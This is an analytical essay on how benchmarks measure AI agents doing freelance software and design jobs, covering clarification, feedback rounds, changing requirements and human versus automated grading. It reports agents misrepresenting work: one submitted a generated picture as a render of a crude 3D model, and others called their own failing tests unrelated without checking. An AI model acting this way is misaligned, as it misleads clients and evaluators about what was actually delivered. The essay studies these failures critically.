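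An agent can redo a job for very little money. GPT-6 Astra's model calls cost about $5 per SWE-Clar job, while clients had paid at least $4,000 for each one. Most of the loss from a wrong guess therefore falls on the client, who has to notice the mistake before anyone can correct it.

Benchmarks account only crudely for the burden of asking questions. In HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues score an agent's questions by combining recall (the share of gaps it asked about) and precision (the share of its questions that hit a gap). An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall and 8% precision, and the combined score, a harmonic mean, is 14.5%. This penalizes agents that ask about everything, but it gives a question about the file format the same weight as one about the tax accounts. HiL-Bench also contains no harmless gaps, so it can't show whether an agent knows when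 to leave a small point alone.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and Sehwag (2026) come closer to the owner's problem. They remove details from a task, run agents on it several times, and classify each gap as critical to the outcome, as leading to different results from one run to the next, or as benign. A benchmark could use these categories to penalise questions about benign gaps. It would still have to estimate how much a wrong guess would cost a particular client, which depends on the business as much as on the code.

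### How realistic is a simulated client?

The simulated clients in these experiments have the complete requirements, reply immediately and never lose patience. Some can barely hold a conversation, such as the one in HiL-Bench, which gives a prepared answer if the model asks about a planted gap and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". *ClarEval* (2026) uses a scripted client with a lookup table. Such clients are cheap to run and treat every model the same, but their scripts can be wrong about what is unclear. If a model asks about a real ambiguity that Fang and colleagues overlooked, the client in ClarifyCodeBench replies that there is none.

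Simulated clients that are given more freedom make mistakes too. Li and colleagues had the model that played the client also play a supervisor, which checked each of the client's 4,418 replies before the agent saw it. The supervisor sent back 561 replies for revision. About 300 of these (7% of all replies) were wrong before revision, and about 58 were wrong after it.

In the most direct comparison with people, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 31 language models and 451 people played the customer in the same 165 tasks from τ-bench. The models gave more information at the start, objected less often when a conversation went wrong, and tended to rate the agent more favourably. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) likewise found that simulated users were more polite than real ones and more likely to ask questions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports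 that when researchers trained a model on real conversations to imitate users more closely, assistants' measured performance dropped substantially.

This suggests that clarification benchmarks overstate how much asking would help with real clients. The evidence is indirect, because changing a flight is very different from commissioning software, and none of these comparisons involved freelance clients. The benchmarks may also understate the benefit of asking. SWE-Clar's client answers only what the agent asks, whereas a talkative client may reveal half of the hidden requirements even if the agent's questions are poor. The garden shop's owner, for example, also mentioned the couples when asked about duplicates.

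Rankings are safer than absolute scores only if the simulated client treats all agents alike. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested four existing methods for checking simulated users. None detected a simulated user that gave a chosen agent more favourable feedback, even though this bias changed the agents' scores and ranks. In SWE-Clar, GPT-5.6 Luna played the client for all nine models, including itself. It came joint seventh, and tests decided whether each job passed, so there is no sign that playing its own client raised its score much.

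Simulated clients based on records of real people may be more lifelike. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) builds them from recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents. Each simulated client has the original user's intentions and standards, so it can respond to work the user never saw.

Most simulated clients also start with their final requirements. When a client in SWE-Clar's source conversations changed a requirement, Li and colleagues kept the final version. A simulated garden shop owner built this way could tell the agent on the first day to sort the list by town, though the real owner thought of that only after seeing the list sorted by surname.

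## How do models handle feedback and changed requirements?

When the garden shop's owner asked for the leading zeros back, the freelancer had to fix a fault. Sorting by town changes what the script is supposed to do, and the difficulty of making that change depends partly on how the freelancer wrote the script. A model could be good at fixing faults but bad at adapting its code to new requirements, or the reverse.

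### A second attempt at 322 small jobs

Yi and colleagues at Upwork used their benchmark, UpBench, to test how well agents fix faults. It contains 322 fixed-price jobs that freelancers had checked for completeness. Upwork reports that 90% of the jobs had budgets between $10 and $200, and that it left out open-ended and complex work as unsuitable for agents. Rabinovich (2025) reports in *Upwork's New Human+Agent Productivity Index Reveals Up to 70% Boost in Work* that simple jobs like these account for less than 6% of the value of the work sold on the platform.

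An agent first attempted each job alone. An experienced freelancer then graded the result against the job's rubric and added comments. If the work missed any required criterion, the agent usually received the comments and tried once more. The table shows the results from November 2025, and its job counts are calculated from the published percentages. All three models are now several generations old.

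| Model | Completed at first attempt | Completed after feedback | Second attempts that succeeded | Software jobs, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 37 of 159 (23%) | 68% to 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 40 of 222 (18%) | 58% to 74% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 45 of 237 (19%) | 53% to 63% |

The last column covers web, mobile and software development. Its percentages and the job counts for other categories are consistent with only 19 jobs in this category. Feedback therefore turned three failed software jobs into successes for Claude, three for Gemini and two for GPT-5.

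Upwork's headline figure, a boost of "up to 70%", comes from GPT-5, which went from 63 completed jobs to 108. That is 71% more jobs, but its completion rate rose by only 14 percentage points.

The agents were basic and could read attachments and save files but had no web access. Feedback couldn't have helped them with one of Upwork's five sample jobs, which is to copy every bank listed on a website into a spreadsheet. Yi and colleagues say that the results don't represent agents with better tools.

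### Did the feedback help?

The scores could only go up, because agents retried only the jobs they had failed. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test how many of those jobs the agents would have passed on a second try without feedback, so they can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of a second chance.

The success rates don't rule out that the comments contributed nothing, although that seems unlikely, since they told the agent which criteria it had missed. Claude completed 39.8% of jobs at the first attempt but only 23% at the second. For Gemini and GPT-5, the two rates are nearly the same. If every job had been equally hard and the attempts had been independent, Claude would have completed about 40% of its failed jobs just by trying again. Jobs that an agent has already failed are harder than average, so the success rate from retrying alone would be lower,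 but nobody knows by how much.

Inconsistent grading could also have raised the scores. Suppose a job has 12 required criteria, and a grader wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that the work meets. A perfect deliverable would then fail about 21% of the time, and if the agent resubmitted the same file, it would probably pass. Graders looked again only at failed jobs, so each corrected mistake of this kind would count as improvement. Without a measure of how often graders agree, nobody can tell how large this effect was. Upwork says the freelancers who scored the work also guided the agent through its next attempt, so they were partly judging the results of their own advice.

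Some of the rubrics also look odd. In another of Upwork's samples, a start-up wants a 500-word medical blog post and promises to supply the topic and keywords later, so the job should have failed the completeness check. The rubric specifies that the post "contains 621 words", has a particular title about obesity and names a certain doctor three times, so it seems to describe one finished post. The client's attachment may have contained these details. If it didn't, the agent could have learned them only from the rubric or the grader. Yi and colleagues' published algorithm gives the agent the rubric before its first attempt, which is more help than a freelancer gets.

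The rubrics leave out much of what a client would complain about. Rabinovich, Upwork's chief technology officer, says completed projects may fall short of the original freelancer's quality because nobody scored tone or style. UpBench therefore tests whether an agent can correct a listed fault, but gives little evidence of whether it can satisfy a client who dislikes how the contact sheet looks.

Upwork has a commercial interest in the answer because its business depends on clients hiring people. Rabinovich writes that the results validate the company's "core thesis" that people and AI will work together, and VentureBeat reports that Upwork is also building Uma, an agent that would divide clients' jobs between people and AI. Upwork has been fairly open about the limits of its figures, and its interest doesn't make them wrong. But they don't include the comparison that would show how much the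 human reviewers added.

*Tendem* (Toloka, 2025) reports a similar result for Toloka's combination of people and AI. Reviewers rated 74.5% of its outputs on 94 tasks as good, compared with 53.2% for freelancers hired on Upwork and 40.4% for ChatGPT Agent. Toloka's experts can do part of the work themselves, so this isn't a test of feedback either. One person rated each task, and Toloka sells the service that was rated highest.

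### When is a review worth paying for?

Even if feedback helps, it costs money. Yi and colleagues give a formula for when it is worth buying. Let s be the chance that a method succeeds, V the value of a successful job to the client, and c the cost of the method. The expected net value is s × V − c. Setting this equal for a method with higher success and higher cost (H) and one with lower success and lower cost (L) gives the break-even value:

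V* = (cH − cL) / (sH − sL)

Human review raised Claude's success rate on software jobs from 68% to 84%. Suppose each review costs $10, or about $30 an hour at VentureBeat's figure of about 20 minutes per review. Reviewing 100 such jobs would then cost $1,000 and produce 16 more successes, so each extra success would have to be worth at least $62.50 to cover the cost, ignoring the small expense of running the model again. The customer list is presumably worth more than that to an owner who agreed to pay $80 for it, but the $40 contact sheet may not be.

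This estimate is based on three rescued jobs. The break-even value would be $95 if the review had rescued two of the 19, and $190 if it had rescued one.

The formula also assigns a failed job a value of zero, although a failed job can do harm. If each failure costs the client L dollars, the review pays for itself when V + L exceeds $62.50. A $30 job is worth reviewing if a failure would cause more than $32.50 of damage.

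A client also has cheaper options than the $10 review. The client could tell the agent only that its work had failed, or have another model review the work, as a critic agent does in some tests on the Remote Labor Index, a different benchmark of freelance projects. The $10 review is worth buying only if it also works better than these options.

### Requirements that arrive in stages

UpBench's rubrics stayed the same between attempts, so it did not test how agents handle changed requirements. Earlier research suggested that they would do this badly. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and revealed at most one piece per turn. Average performance fell from 90% when models received the whole instruction at once to 65% when they received it in pieces. It fell even in two-turn conversations, and models that went wrong tended not to recover.

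*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with coding agents. Its benchmark, FeatureLoop, has 61 tasks, each with two to eight stages, based on existing software projects. In one task, the user of a drawing program makes a new requirement by asking for connecting lines that follow a shape when someone drags it. If a line then stays where it was, a message saying so is a fault report. Feng and colleagues sent new requirements and fault reports separately, and compared three ways of giving agents the same task.

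| | All requirements at the start | Requirements in stages | In stages, with fault reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% |
| Hy3 | 21.3% | 32.8% | 36.1% |

Several differences may explain why stages helped here but hurt in the 2025 experiment. The 2025 researchers gave models fragments of one request, whereas each FeatureLoop stage is a request for something that works by itself. FeatureLoop's agents are also newer, and they get a whole coding session for each request. The evaluator also helps them by checking the code before each new request and leaving out anything that already works, so the agent can see what is still missing. Real clients do this only if they test the software carefully.

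When a stage failed its tests, the agent got up to two fault reports and two chances to fix it. These reports raised the average by another 12.5 points, but only 15.4% of failed stages then passed completely. About a fifth of successful repairs to a single requirement left another one unmet, and 11.4% of requirements that had worked at one point failed a later check.

To reach their scores, GPT-6 Astra needed an average of two fault reports per task and Hy3 about four. Allowing fault reports also increased the average number of tokens (the units of text that models read and write) by 47%. Like Yi and colleagues, Feng and colleagues didn't test extra attempts without feedback, so some of the 12.5 points may come from the extra attempts rather than the feedback.

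In about three quarters of the failed runs, the agent had not properly checked what the user would do. Some agents tested an internal part of the program, found that it worked, and never noticed that the finished application still used the old version. In the garden shop, the equivalent would be writing a correct function for sorting by town, testing it, and delivering a script that never calls it.

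### Do earlier choices make later changes harder?

A client who asks for a change may not have noticed the faults in the first version. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with ten agents on 73 tasks taken from the histories of real projects. Each agent extended its own code over 2 to 10 stages without being told whether the earlier stages worked. On average, agents passed 62.7% of first stages but completed only 28.5% of whole features. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 83.6% and 49.3%.

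Most of that fall occurs because completing a feature requires passing several stages in a row, not because later changes are harder. Agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time, and when they had passed all earlier stages, they passed the next one 70.1% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives 44%, almost exactly the success rate on two-stage tasks. On tasks with five or more stages, the same calculation predicts about 15%, but agents completed only 1.5%. Longer tasks may be harder from the beginning. In addition, a quarter of the runs that passed the last stage's tests failed the final check, which tests the whole feature and caught problems that the stage tests missed.

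However, agents did much worse after a failed stage. They passed the tests for the next stage's new behaviour 70.2% of the time after a successful stage and 22.6% after a failed one. The gap appeared for every agent, and a similar gap remained when Wang and colleagues compared results on the same stage of the same task, so weak agents and difficult tasks are unlikely to explain all of it. Using the run records, the researchers attributed 72.9% of failures in later stages at least partly to faults left over from earlier ones.

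In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent gave no sign of having noticed the earlier error. When agents did notice it, they repaired it in 34 of 50 cases. So if the garden shop's owner overlooked the missing zeros and asked only for sorting by town, the agent would probably sort the list and leave the phone numbers wrong. Agents also tended to dismiss their own failing tests. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent said the failure was unrelated or had been there before, but it had checked this against the starting code in only 23 cases.

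*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared agents working on their own earlier code with agents starting from a correct reference version. In 57% of the failed rounds, the same model succeeded when it started from the reference code. The figure was 15% in the first round, where there is no earlier code to inherit, and 59% by the seventh. The first-round figure gives a rough idea of how often a fresh attempt succeeds by luck.

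The scoring weakens this apparently strong evidence that agents are held back by their own code. After one failure, an agent scores zero for all the remaining rounds without attempting them. The 57% probably includes those rounds, in which case many of the changes it counts are ones the agent might have managed if it had tried them.

Code can also pass its tests and still be hard to extend. In *FeatureArc*, each request specifies the names and formats to use, which leaves less room for bad design. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives agents more freedom. One of its tasks is to write a program that searches source code, at first only in Python. The next request adds JavaScript and C++, and a later one adds three more languages. An agent that scatters Python-specific rules through its first version will have to rewrite much of it.

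Orlanski and colleagues measured how far complexity builds up in a few functions. They weighted each function by multiplying its number of independent paths (a standard measure of how much it branches) by the square root of its length in lines. Their "structural erosion" score is the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. For example, a 100-line function with 16 paths weighs 160. A 25-line function with 4 paths weighs 20, so eight of them also weigh 160. A program made of these nine functions scores 50%.

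This score rose during 77% of the runs. The agents' code was about twice as eroded as the code in 473 human-written projects, and more repetitive. Asking for cleaner code improved the first version but didn't slow the decline. No agent passed every test in any of the 36 tasks, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of the stages. That figure rose to 28.1% when Orlanski and colleagues ignored the tests carried over from earlier stages, so old faults and newly broken features account for a large part of its failures.

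It is less clear that messy code caused the other failures. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the start and end of a task, even though agents were changing a smaller share of the code. Clumsy design may be one reason, but the programs had also grown, and the agents began each stage without memory of the previous conversation, so they had more to read each time.

There is good evidence that undetected faults make later changes fail, but only indirect evidence that poor design does. A better experiment would ask the same agent to make the same change to two versions of a program, one tidy and one messy, that both pass every test.

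### Changing your mind

Most of these later requests add to the earlier requirements without replacing any. But the owner's request to sort by town replaces the earlier request to sort by surname, since the list can't be in both orders. Shen and colleagues included such conflicts in their benchmark, as well as corrections to existing behaviour. In the early rounds, agents passed 43.2% of the requests that extended the program, 31.9% of the ones that corrected it and 25.0% of the ones that contradicted an earlier requirement. The benchmark has only 26 tasks and the agents are from the spring of 2026 or earlier, so the exact figures matter less than their order.

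An agent can fail a conflict by adding the new behaviour without removing the old. For example, a script might sort the main list by town but still print the delivery sheet by surname because a second function does its own sorting. Shen and colleagues found this failure mainly among mid-performing agents. Weaker agents usually failed before they reached a conflict, and the strongest more often broke something that had been working.

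A freelancer on a fixed price also has to decide whether a change is part of the job. In these experiments, agents do whatever the next message asks. Feng and colleagues' evaluator even sorts the messages into new requirements and fault reports before sending them, and Upwork left out jobs whose price had changed. The decision probably comes up often. Wang and colleagues found follow-up messages in 43.5% of the programming sessions they examined at Tencent, the Chinese technology company where most of the team works. According to a model's labels, 30.1% of the first follow-ups added a constraint, 19.7% clarified a requirement and 17.9% asked for more features. Unlike a Tencent programmer, the garden shop's owner might have to pay extra for such a request, and an agent that agrees to every one could work for weeks on an $80 milestone.

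## Who can judge design and other matters of taste?

The garden shop's owner could say exactly what was wrong with the phone numbers, but could describe the problem with the contact sheet only by saying it looked like a tax form. Many programming jobs involve decisions that clients judge by this kind of overall impression, such as how to lay out a website's pages, how quickly a game gets harder, and which of many possible charts to use for sales figures.

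### Where taste enters a programming job

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is a benchmark of whole freelance projects, from building web games to editing video. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations, released it in October 2025. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) includes several of the project briefs. Two of them are for Mega Merge, a web game in which players drop objects into a box and combine matching ones, and a web dashboard that shows countries' happiness scores on a map. Both briefs include some requirements that a program can test and some that it can't.

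| What the brief requires | What a test could check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A "gratifying" sound when two objects merge | A sound plays | Whether anyone would want to hear it 200 times |
| Objects that bounce slightly when they land | The height of the bounce | Whether the game is pleasant to play |
| Only the essential controls on the screen | The score and the pause button are there | Whether the rest of the screen is distracting |
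| A second chart linked to the map | Clicking on a country highlights it in the chart | Whether a visitor can understand the chart |
| A design that suits the theme of happiness | Very little | Whether it does |

Suppose the garden shop's owner orders a website. A test can check that orders arrive and that the text is large enough to read and stands out from the background. A black page with neon-green headings could pass all of these checks and still put off customers. A test compares the work with something the researcher decided in advance, but many different pages would suit the shop. A rule against black backgrounds wouldn't help much, since a good designer could make one work.

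A detailed rubric has the same problem. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a rubric for each project, and found that a deliverable could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. Rubrics are probably worst at judging what a designer chose to leave out. A dashboard with a map and one chart may be better than one with a map and eight charts, but a designer scored on a list of required features gets no credit for leaving out the other seven.

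### People as judges

Mazeika and colleagues therefore had people compare each AI deliverable with a professional's. To get the projects, they paid 358 experienced Upwork freelancers an average of $41 for each sample of past work. They collected 550 projects this way, added some from other sources, and kept 240. These cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the most expensive cost $22,500.

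Each RLI project has a brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The freelancers supplied the briefs, and the researchers asked them for anything missing. The agents' instructions include "Do not ask any questions." So RLI, like UpBench, leaves out most of the difficulty of finding out what the client wants and tests whether an agent can do the job well once it knows.

A judge reads the brief, looks through both deliverables and picks one of three verdicts:

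1. The AI's work is worse than the professional's, and a reasonable client wouldn't accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It is acceptable and also better overall.

Three judges assess each deliverable, and the majority decides. If the professional's work has minor flaws or omissions, the judges are supposed to forgive the same faults in the AI's. They stop as soon as they find a flaw that makes the work unusable. The automation rate is the share of projects with a verdict of 2 or 3.

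The "reasonable client" standard is meant to keep the judges' personal preferences out of the verdict. This makes the results more consistent, but it also means that RLI tests whether an agent can produce professional work, which is only part of satisfying a particular person. A reasonable client would accept a competent contact sheet in purple, but the garden shop's owner might hate purple and would be entitled to ask for another colour.

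The judges also know which deliverable is the AI's, unlike the maintainers in METR's blind review. Their training covers common faults in AI-made work, so they may look harder for flaws in it than in another freelancer's work. METR also measured how often its maintainers accepted human patches, but Mazeika and colleagues don't report how often their judges would accept a second freelancer's version of the same project. If they accepted 80% of such versions, an agent with an automation rate of 40% would be halfway to the level of a typical professional.

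### How much of it is programming?

Several of RLI's exclusions affect programming. Judges view the work on a web-based platform, so RLI excludes desktop applications and back-end development, which is work on the parts of a system that users never see. It also excludes mobile development, software testing, and any job that requires talking to the client, working in a team or using the client's live systems. It omits search-engine optimisation because the results take time to appear, and content writing because AI could already do much of it.

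Most of the remaining programming work produces something a judge can view in a browser. About five of the 23 categories usually involve writing code: web development, web and mobile design, game development, data analysis and data extraction. Game development is one of the seven largest categories. "Scripts & Utilities" is not among the 23, so a job like the customer list would probably be missing, although the contact sheet could qualify as graphic design.

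Mazeika and colleagues show the share of software projects in a chart but don't give a percentage. RLI puts less emphasis on software, research and writing than earlier benchmarks do, which they present as more realistic. But they compare RLI with Upwork by counting categories of work, and they note that counting actual jobs would show more software.

Mazeika and colleagues don't report separate scores for programming projects. Their examples suggest that the 2025 agents could write code but had trouble judging what it produced. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a simple web visualisation to a professional standard, and agents generally did well at writing code for interactive charts. Agents also built web games that worked but looked amateurish. The researchers say many failures in web and game development happened because the agents couldn't check their work by looking at it and using it.

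### From 6 projects to 99

Manus was the best agent at launch, scoring 2.5%. The next table converts the record scores into numbers of projects, assuming each score covers all 240.

| Results published | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
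| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Many of the early failures had little to do with taste. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, but 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files, and some had more than one fault. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. A program could have caught that, so the 2.5% partly measured whether agents could hand in a usable file.

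The agents' working conditions then improved a great deal, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes.

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | OpenHands or Scale AI's own, for most agents | Claude Code or Codex CLI, with added control of mouse and keyboard |
| Tools | Image, speech and video generators for some agents | A Linux desktop with over 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics processor if needed |
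| Time limit | One hour by default for agents that operated a desktop | 24 hours |
| Budget per project | Up to $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Review before delivery | None from a separate agent | A critic agent |

The critic agent opens each deliverable, takes screenshots and checks the work against the brief, as a demanding client might. The first agent revises its work until the critic accepts it or the money runs out. The Center for AI Safety added the critic because agents tend to overrate their own work, and reports that the critic improved the results.

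It is unclear how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from better models, because the July results don't include an older model in the new setup. The setup can't explain the whole rise, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had the same tools and critic as Fable 5 and scored 6.3% and 8.3%. Fable 5 did have three times their budget, which the Center for AI Safety justifies by the model's higher price per token. The larger budget gives an expensive model the same chance to finish, but a client would still have to pay for it. If Fable 5's attempts had cost an average of $50, each acceptable deliverable would have cost about $316, more than the median project's price of $200.

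Fable 5's first published score was 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. It covered only 218 of the 240 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was finished. That score corresponds to 35 successes, and it would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), adds that the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty. The later score of 15.8% corresponds to 38 successes out of 240, so the evaluators probably finished the remaining projects and accepted three more.

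The November figure is from the benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3%, GPT-6 Astra at 20.8% and Fable 5.1 at 17.9%. Fable 5.2 came out on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). It completed about 56 more projects than Fable 5.1, which is far too many to be chance. The table doesn't specify the judges or the budget, so a more generous setup may have contributed to the increase.

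None of these figures measures programming separately, so Fable 5.2 could have reached 41.3% whether it completed nearly all of the programming projects or relatively few. The length of a project also doesn't help much in predicting whether an agent will complete it. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates in July stayed level or rose slightly for projects that had taken professionals longer. The models still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

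Requiring a finished, acceptable product also keeps the scores lower than partial credit would. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models real tasks from their own organisation, Epoch AI, including graphic design, and held them to the standard for human staff. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the rubric. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two in its title, none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

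### How far did the judges agree?

Mazeika and colleagues report that judges agreed 94.4% of the time on whether the AI's work was good enough. But nearly all of the work was bad, and judges who reject almost everything will usually agree even by chance. Two judges who each accepted 3% of the deliverables at random would agree about 94% of the time.

The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They re-examined every deliverable that the judges had accepted, to remove false successes. Two of them also reviewed deliverables from 50 random projects, looking for good work that the judges had rejected, and found none. But with a sample of 50, the true rate of such mistakes could be as high as 5.8%. Manus, which had the best score at the time, could therefore have done good enough work on about 8% of the projects instead of 2.5%, although nothing suggests that it did.

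Agreement between judges matters much more now. If two judges each accepted 41% of deliverables at random, they would agree only about half the time, so 94% agreement for Fable 5.2 would be strong evidence that the judges shared a standard. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work gets better and its flaws become harder to spot. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info" on its *Remote Labor Index* page.

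### Could a model do the judging?

Because human judges are slow, the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opens both deliverables in real applications, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted its strictness until its overall acceptance rate for four older models was close to the human judges' rate, then used it unchanged on two newer models.

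| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge | Minimum share of its acceptances that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older models combined | 3.3% | About 3% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 56% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. For GPT-5.5, people accepted 15 projects and the automated judge accepted about 43. Even if the judge's 43 included all 15 that people accepted, it wrongly accepted about 28 others.

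The match on the older models doesn't show that the judge was accurate, because the researchers had tuned it to produce that total, and it could have accepted the wrong 3% of the work. It can't have passed more than about 3% of the unacceptable work from those models, but it passed at least 11% from the newer, better ones, which is at least three times the rate.

The Center for AI Safety argues that judging a project requires the same skill with professional software that agents lack when they do the work. In its example, a client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom and the 3D model used to make them. GPT-5.5's 3D model was a crude, misshapen block without surface textures, so it used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and submitted that as the render. Anyone who opens the 3D file can see that the picture didn't come from it, but a judge who looks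 only at the picture will probably be impressed. The client may not discover the problem until they ask to see the same room with different tiles.

The critic agent may be another reason. The newer models had revised their work until the critic found no more faults or the budget ran out. If the automated judge tended to miss the same faults as the critic, it would miss the ones that remained. The older results came from setups without this critic, so tuning the judge on them wouldn't have revealed the problem. The Center for AI Safety doesn't test this explanation, but an easy test would be to run the judge on the same model's work with and without the critic.

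The automated judge did rank the models well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human results, where 1 would mean the same order. This is mostly because it separated the new models from the much weaker old ones. The judge put Opus 4.8 only about two projects ahead of GPT-5.5, whereas people put it five ahead. Other automated graders have come closer to human judgement. For example, the grader for OpenAI's GDPval benchmark agrees with experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other.

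### Choosing between two pages

People can also compare two AI deliverables with each other. Public voting sites do this with web pages. A visitor describes a page, two unnamed models each build one, and the visitor votes for the better. Enough votes produce a ranking, usually on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the predicted chance that A wins a vote is:

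P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Mazeika and colleagues made a similar ranking for RLI, with paid judges. Manus had a rating of 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 411, so the formula gives Manus about a 64% chance of beating Gemini in a comparison. Yet a reasonable client would have rejected at least 97% of either one's work. Votes are useful for tracking progress because they can show which of two models is better long before either is good enough to hire, but they don't measure how many of the pages anyone would pay for.

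Voting suits matters of taste because nobody has to define good design first. On a public site, the voter also wrote the request and knows what they wanted, while an RLI judge has to imagine what a client would think. But taste varies, and small differences are hard to judge. When RLI's judges compared two AI deliverables, they gave the same answer 56.9% of the time, where guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33%. They directly contradicted each other only 5.9% of the time. In the other cases, presumably, one judge saw a difference and the other didn't.

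A quick vote mostly reflects how a page looks. Suppose two models build a page for the garden shop. One page opens with petals drifting across the screen, and its contact form looks perfect but doesn't send messages. The other is plain, with the opening hours at the top and a form that works. A voter who glances at both will probably choose the page with the petals. The shop's owner might choose it too, and find out a month later that no messages had arrived.

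RLI's examples show the same problem. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but on closer inspection the Center for AI Safety noticed that the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded. The ring would deserve to win a vote against an older model's, but a jeweller would still reject it. RLI's comparisons reduce this problem by asking both which deliverable is closer to being acceptable and which is of higher quality. The quality answer counts only if both deliverables are acceptable, so a pretty page with a broken form shouldn't beat a plain one that works.

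Preferences and checklists can disagree considerably. Anthropic's table includes AA-Briefcase, a knowledge-work benchmark with both a rubric score and an Elo rating. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 61.8% on the rubric and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.2%, but Opus 5.5's Elo rating was 189 points higher. On the usual Elo scale, Opus 5.5 would win about three comparisons out of four. The table doesn't show whether people or models made the comparisons. Their preferences evidently reflect something the rubric omits, which could be sound judgement or just a more attractive layout.

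An expert's first impression is also hard to interpret. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked the model to make the most impressive thing it could for readers of his newsletter. It made a video with a twist at the end, without any feedback, and Mollick saw creativity, judgement and playfulness in it. This is a better test of taste than most benchmark tasks because the request left nearly every creative decision to the model. But this is one viewer's opinion of one video, and the model's task was to impress people quickly, which is different from designing a dashboard that a client has to use every morning.

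### What human judgement costs

RLI's judges spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each verdict. With three verdicts for each of 240 projects, evaluating one agent takes about 137 hours. At a hypothetical $40 an hour, that costs nearly $5,500, not including training the judges and checking their verdicts. Evaluating better agents will cost more, because a judge can reject a corrupted file in seconds but has to examine good work to the end. If verdicts took an average of 20 minutes, evaluating one agent would take 240 hours.

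According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page, manual judging is slow and expensive, which makes it difficult to test new agents often. By November, Anthropic had released two newer versions of the model that led in July.

Even 20 minutes is a short time to judge a project that took a professional 11.5 hours. Someone judging a web game can tell whether it looks good and plays well at first, but may miss a bug that appears after an hour of play, and will learn little about whether another programmer could add a level. On those last two points, human judges of finished products have no advantage over tests and may do worse.

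People are better at seeing faults that nobody listed in advance, as with the bathroom render, so it makes sense to save their time for that. Tests could first remove the games that don't start and the forms that don't send, and an automated judge could then reject the clearly amateurish work. If people had examined only the 43 or so GPT-5.5 deliverables that the automated judge accepted, three 20-minute verdicts on each would have taken about 43 hours in total instead of 240. This works only if the automated judge rarely rejects good work. The Center for AI Safety published how many projects the judge accepted, but not how many of the 15 good ones were among them.

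## Why do benchmarks drawn from freelance work give such different scores?

In autumn 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index (RLI), 19.6% of the jobs in UpBench, and 53% of UpBench's software jobs. The table compares these two benchmarks with the two others that draw on freelance marketplaces.

| | Noever and McKee | SWE-Lancer | UpBench | RLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
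| Source of tasks | 1,115 exercises based on Freelancer.com postings | 1,488 paid Upwork jobs; the public ones are all from Expensify | 322 completed Upwork jobs | 240 past projects, mostly from Upwork freelancers |
| Left out | Hourly jobs, design, consulting | In the public set, work for any other client | Hourly jobs, jobs with several milestones, jobs that need follow-up questions | Contact with clients, back-end and mobile development, content writing |
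| Typical size | A short exercise | 15 minutes to several weeks; about $670 on average | $10 to $200 for 90% of jobs | 11.5 hours and $200 (medians) |
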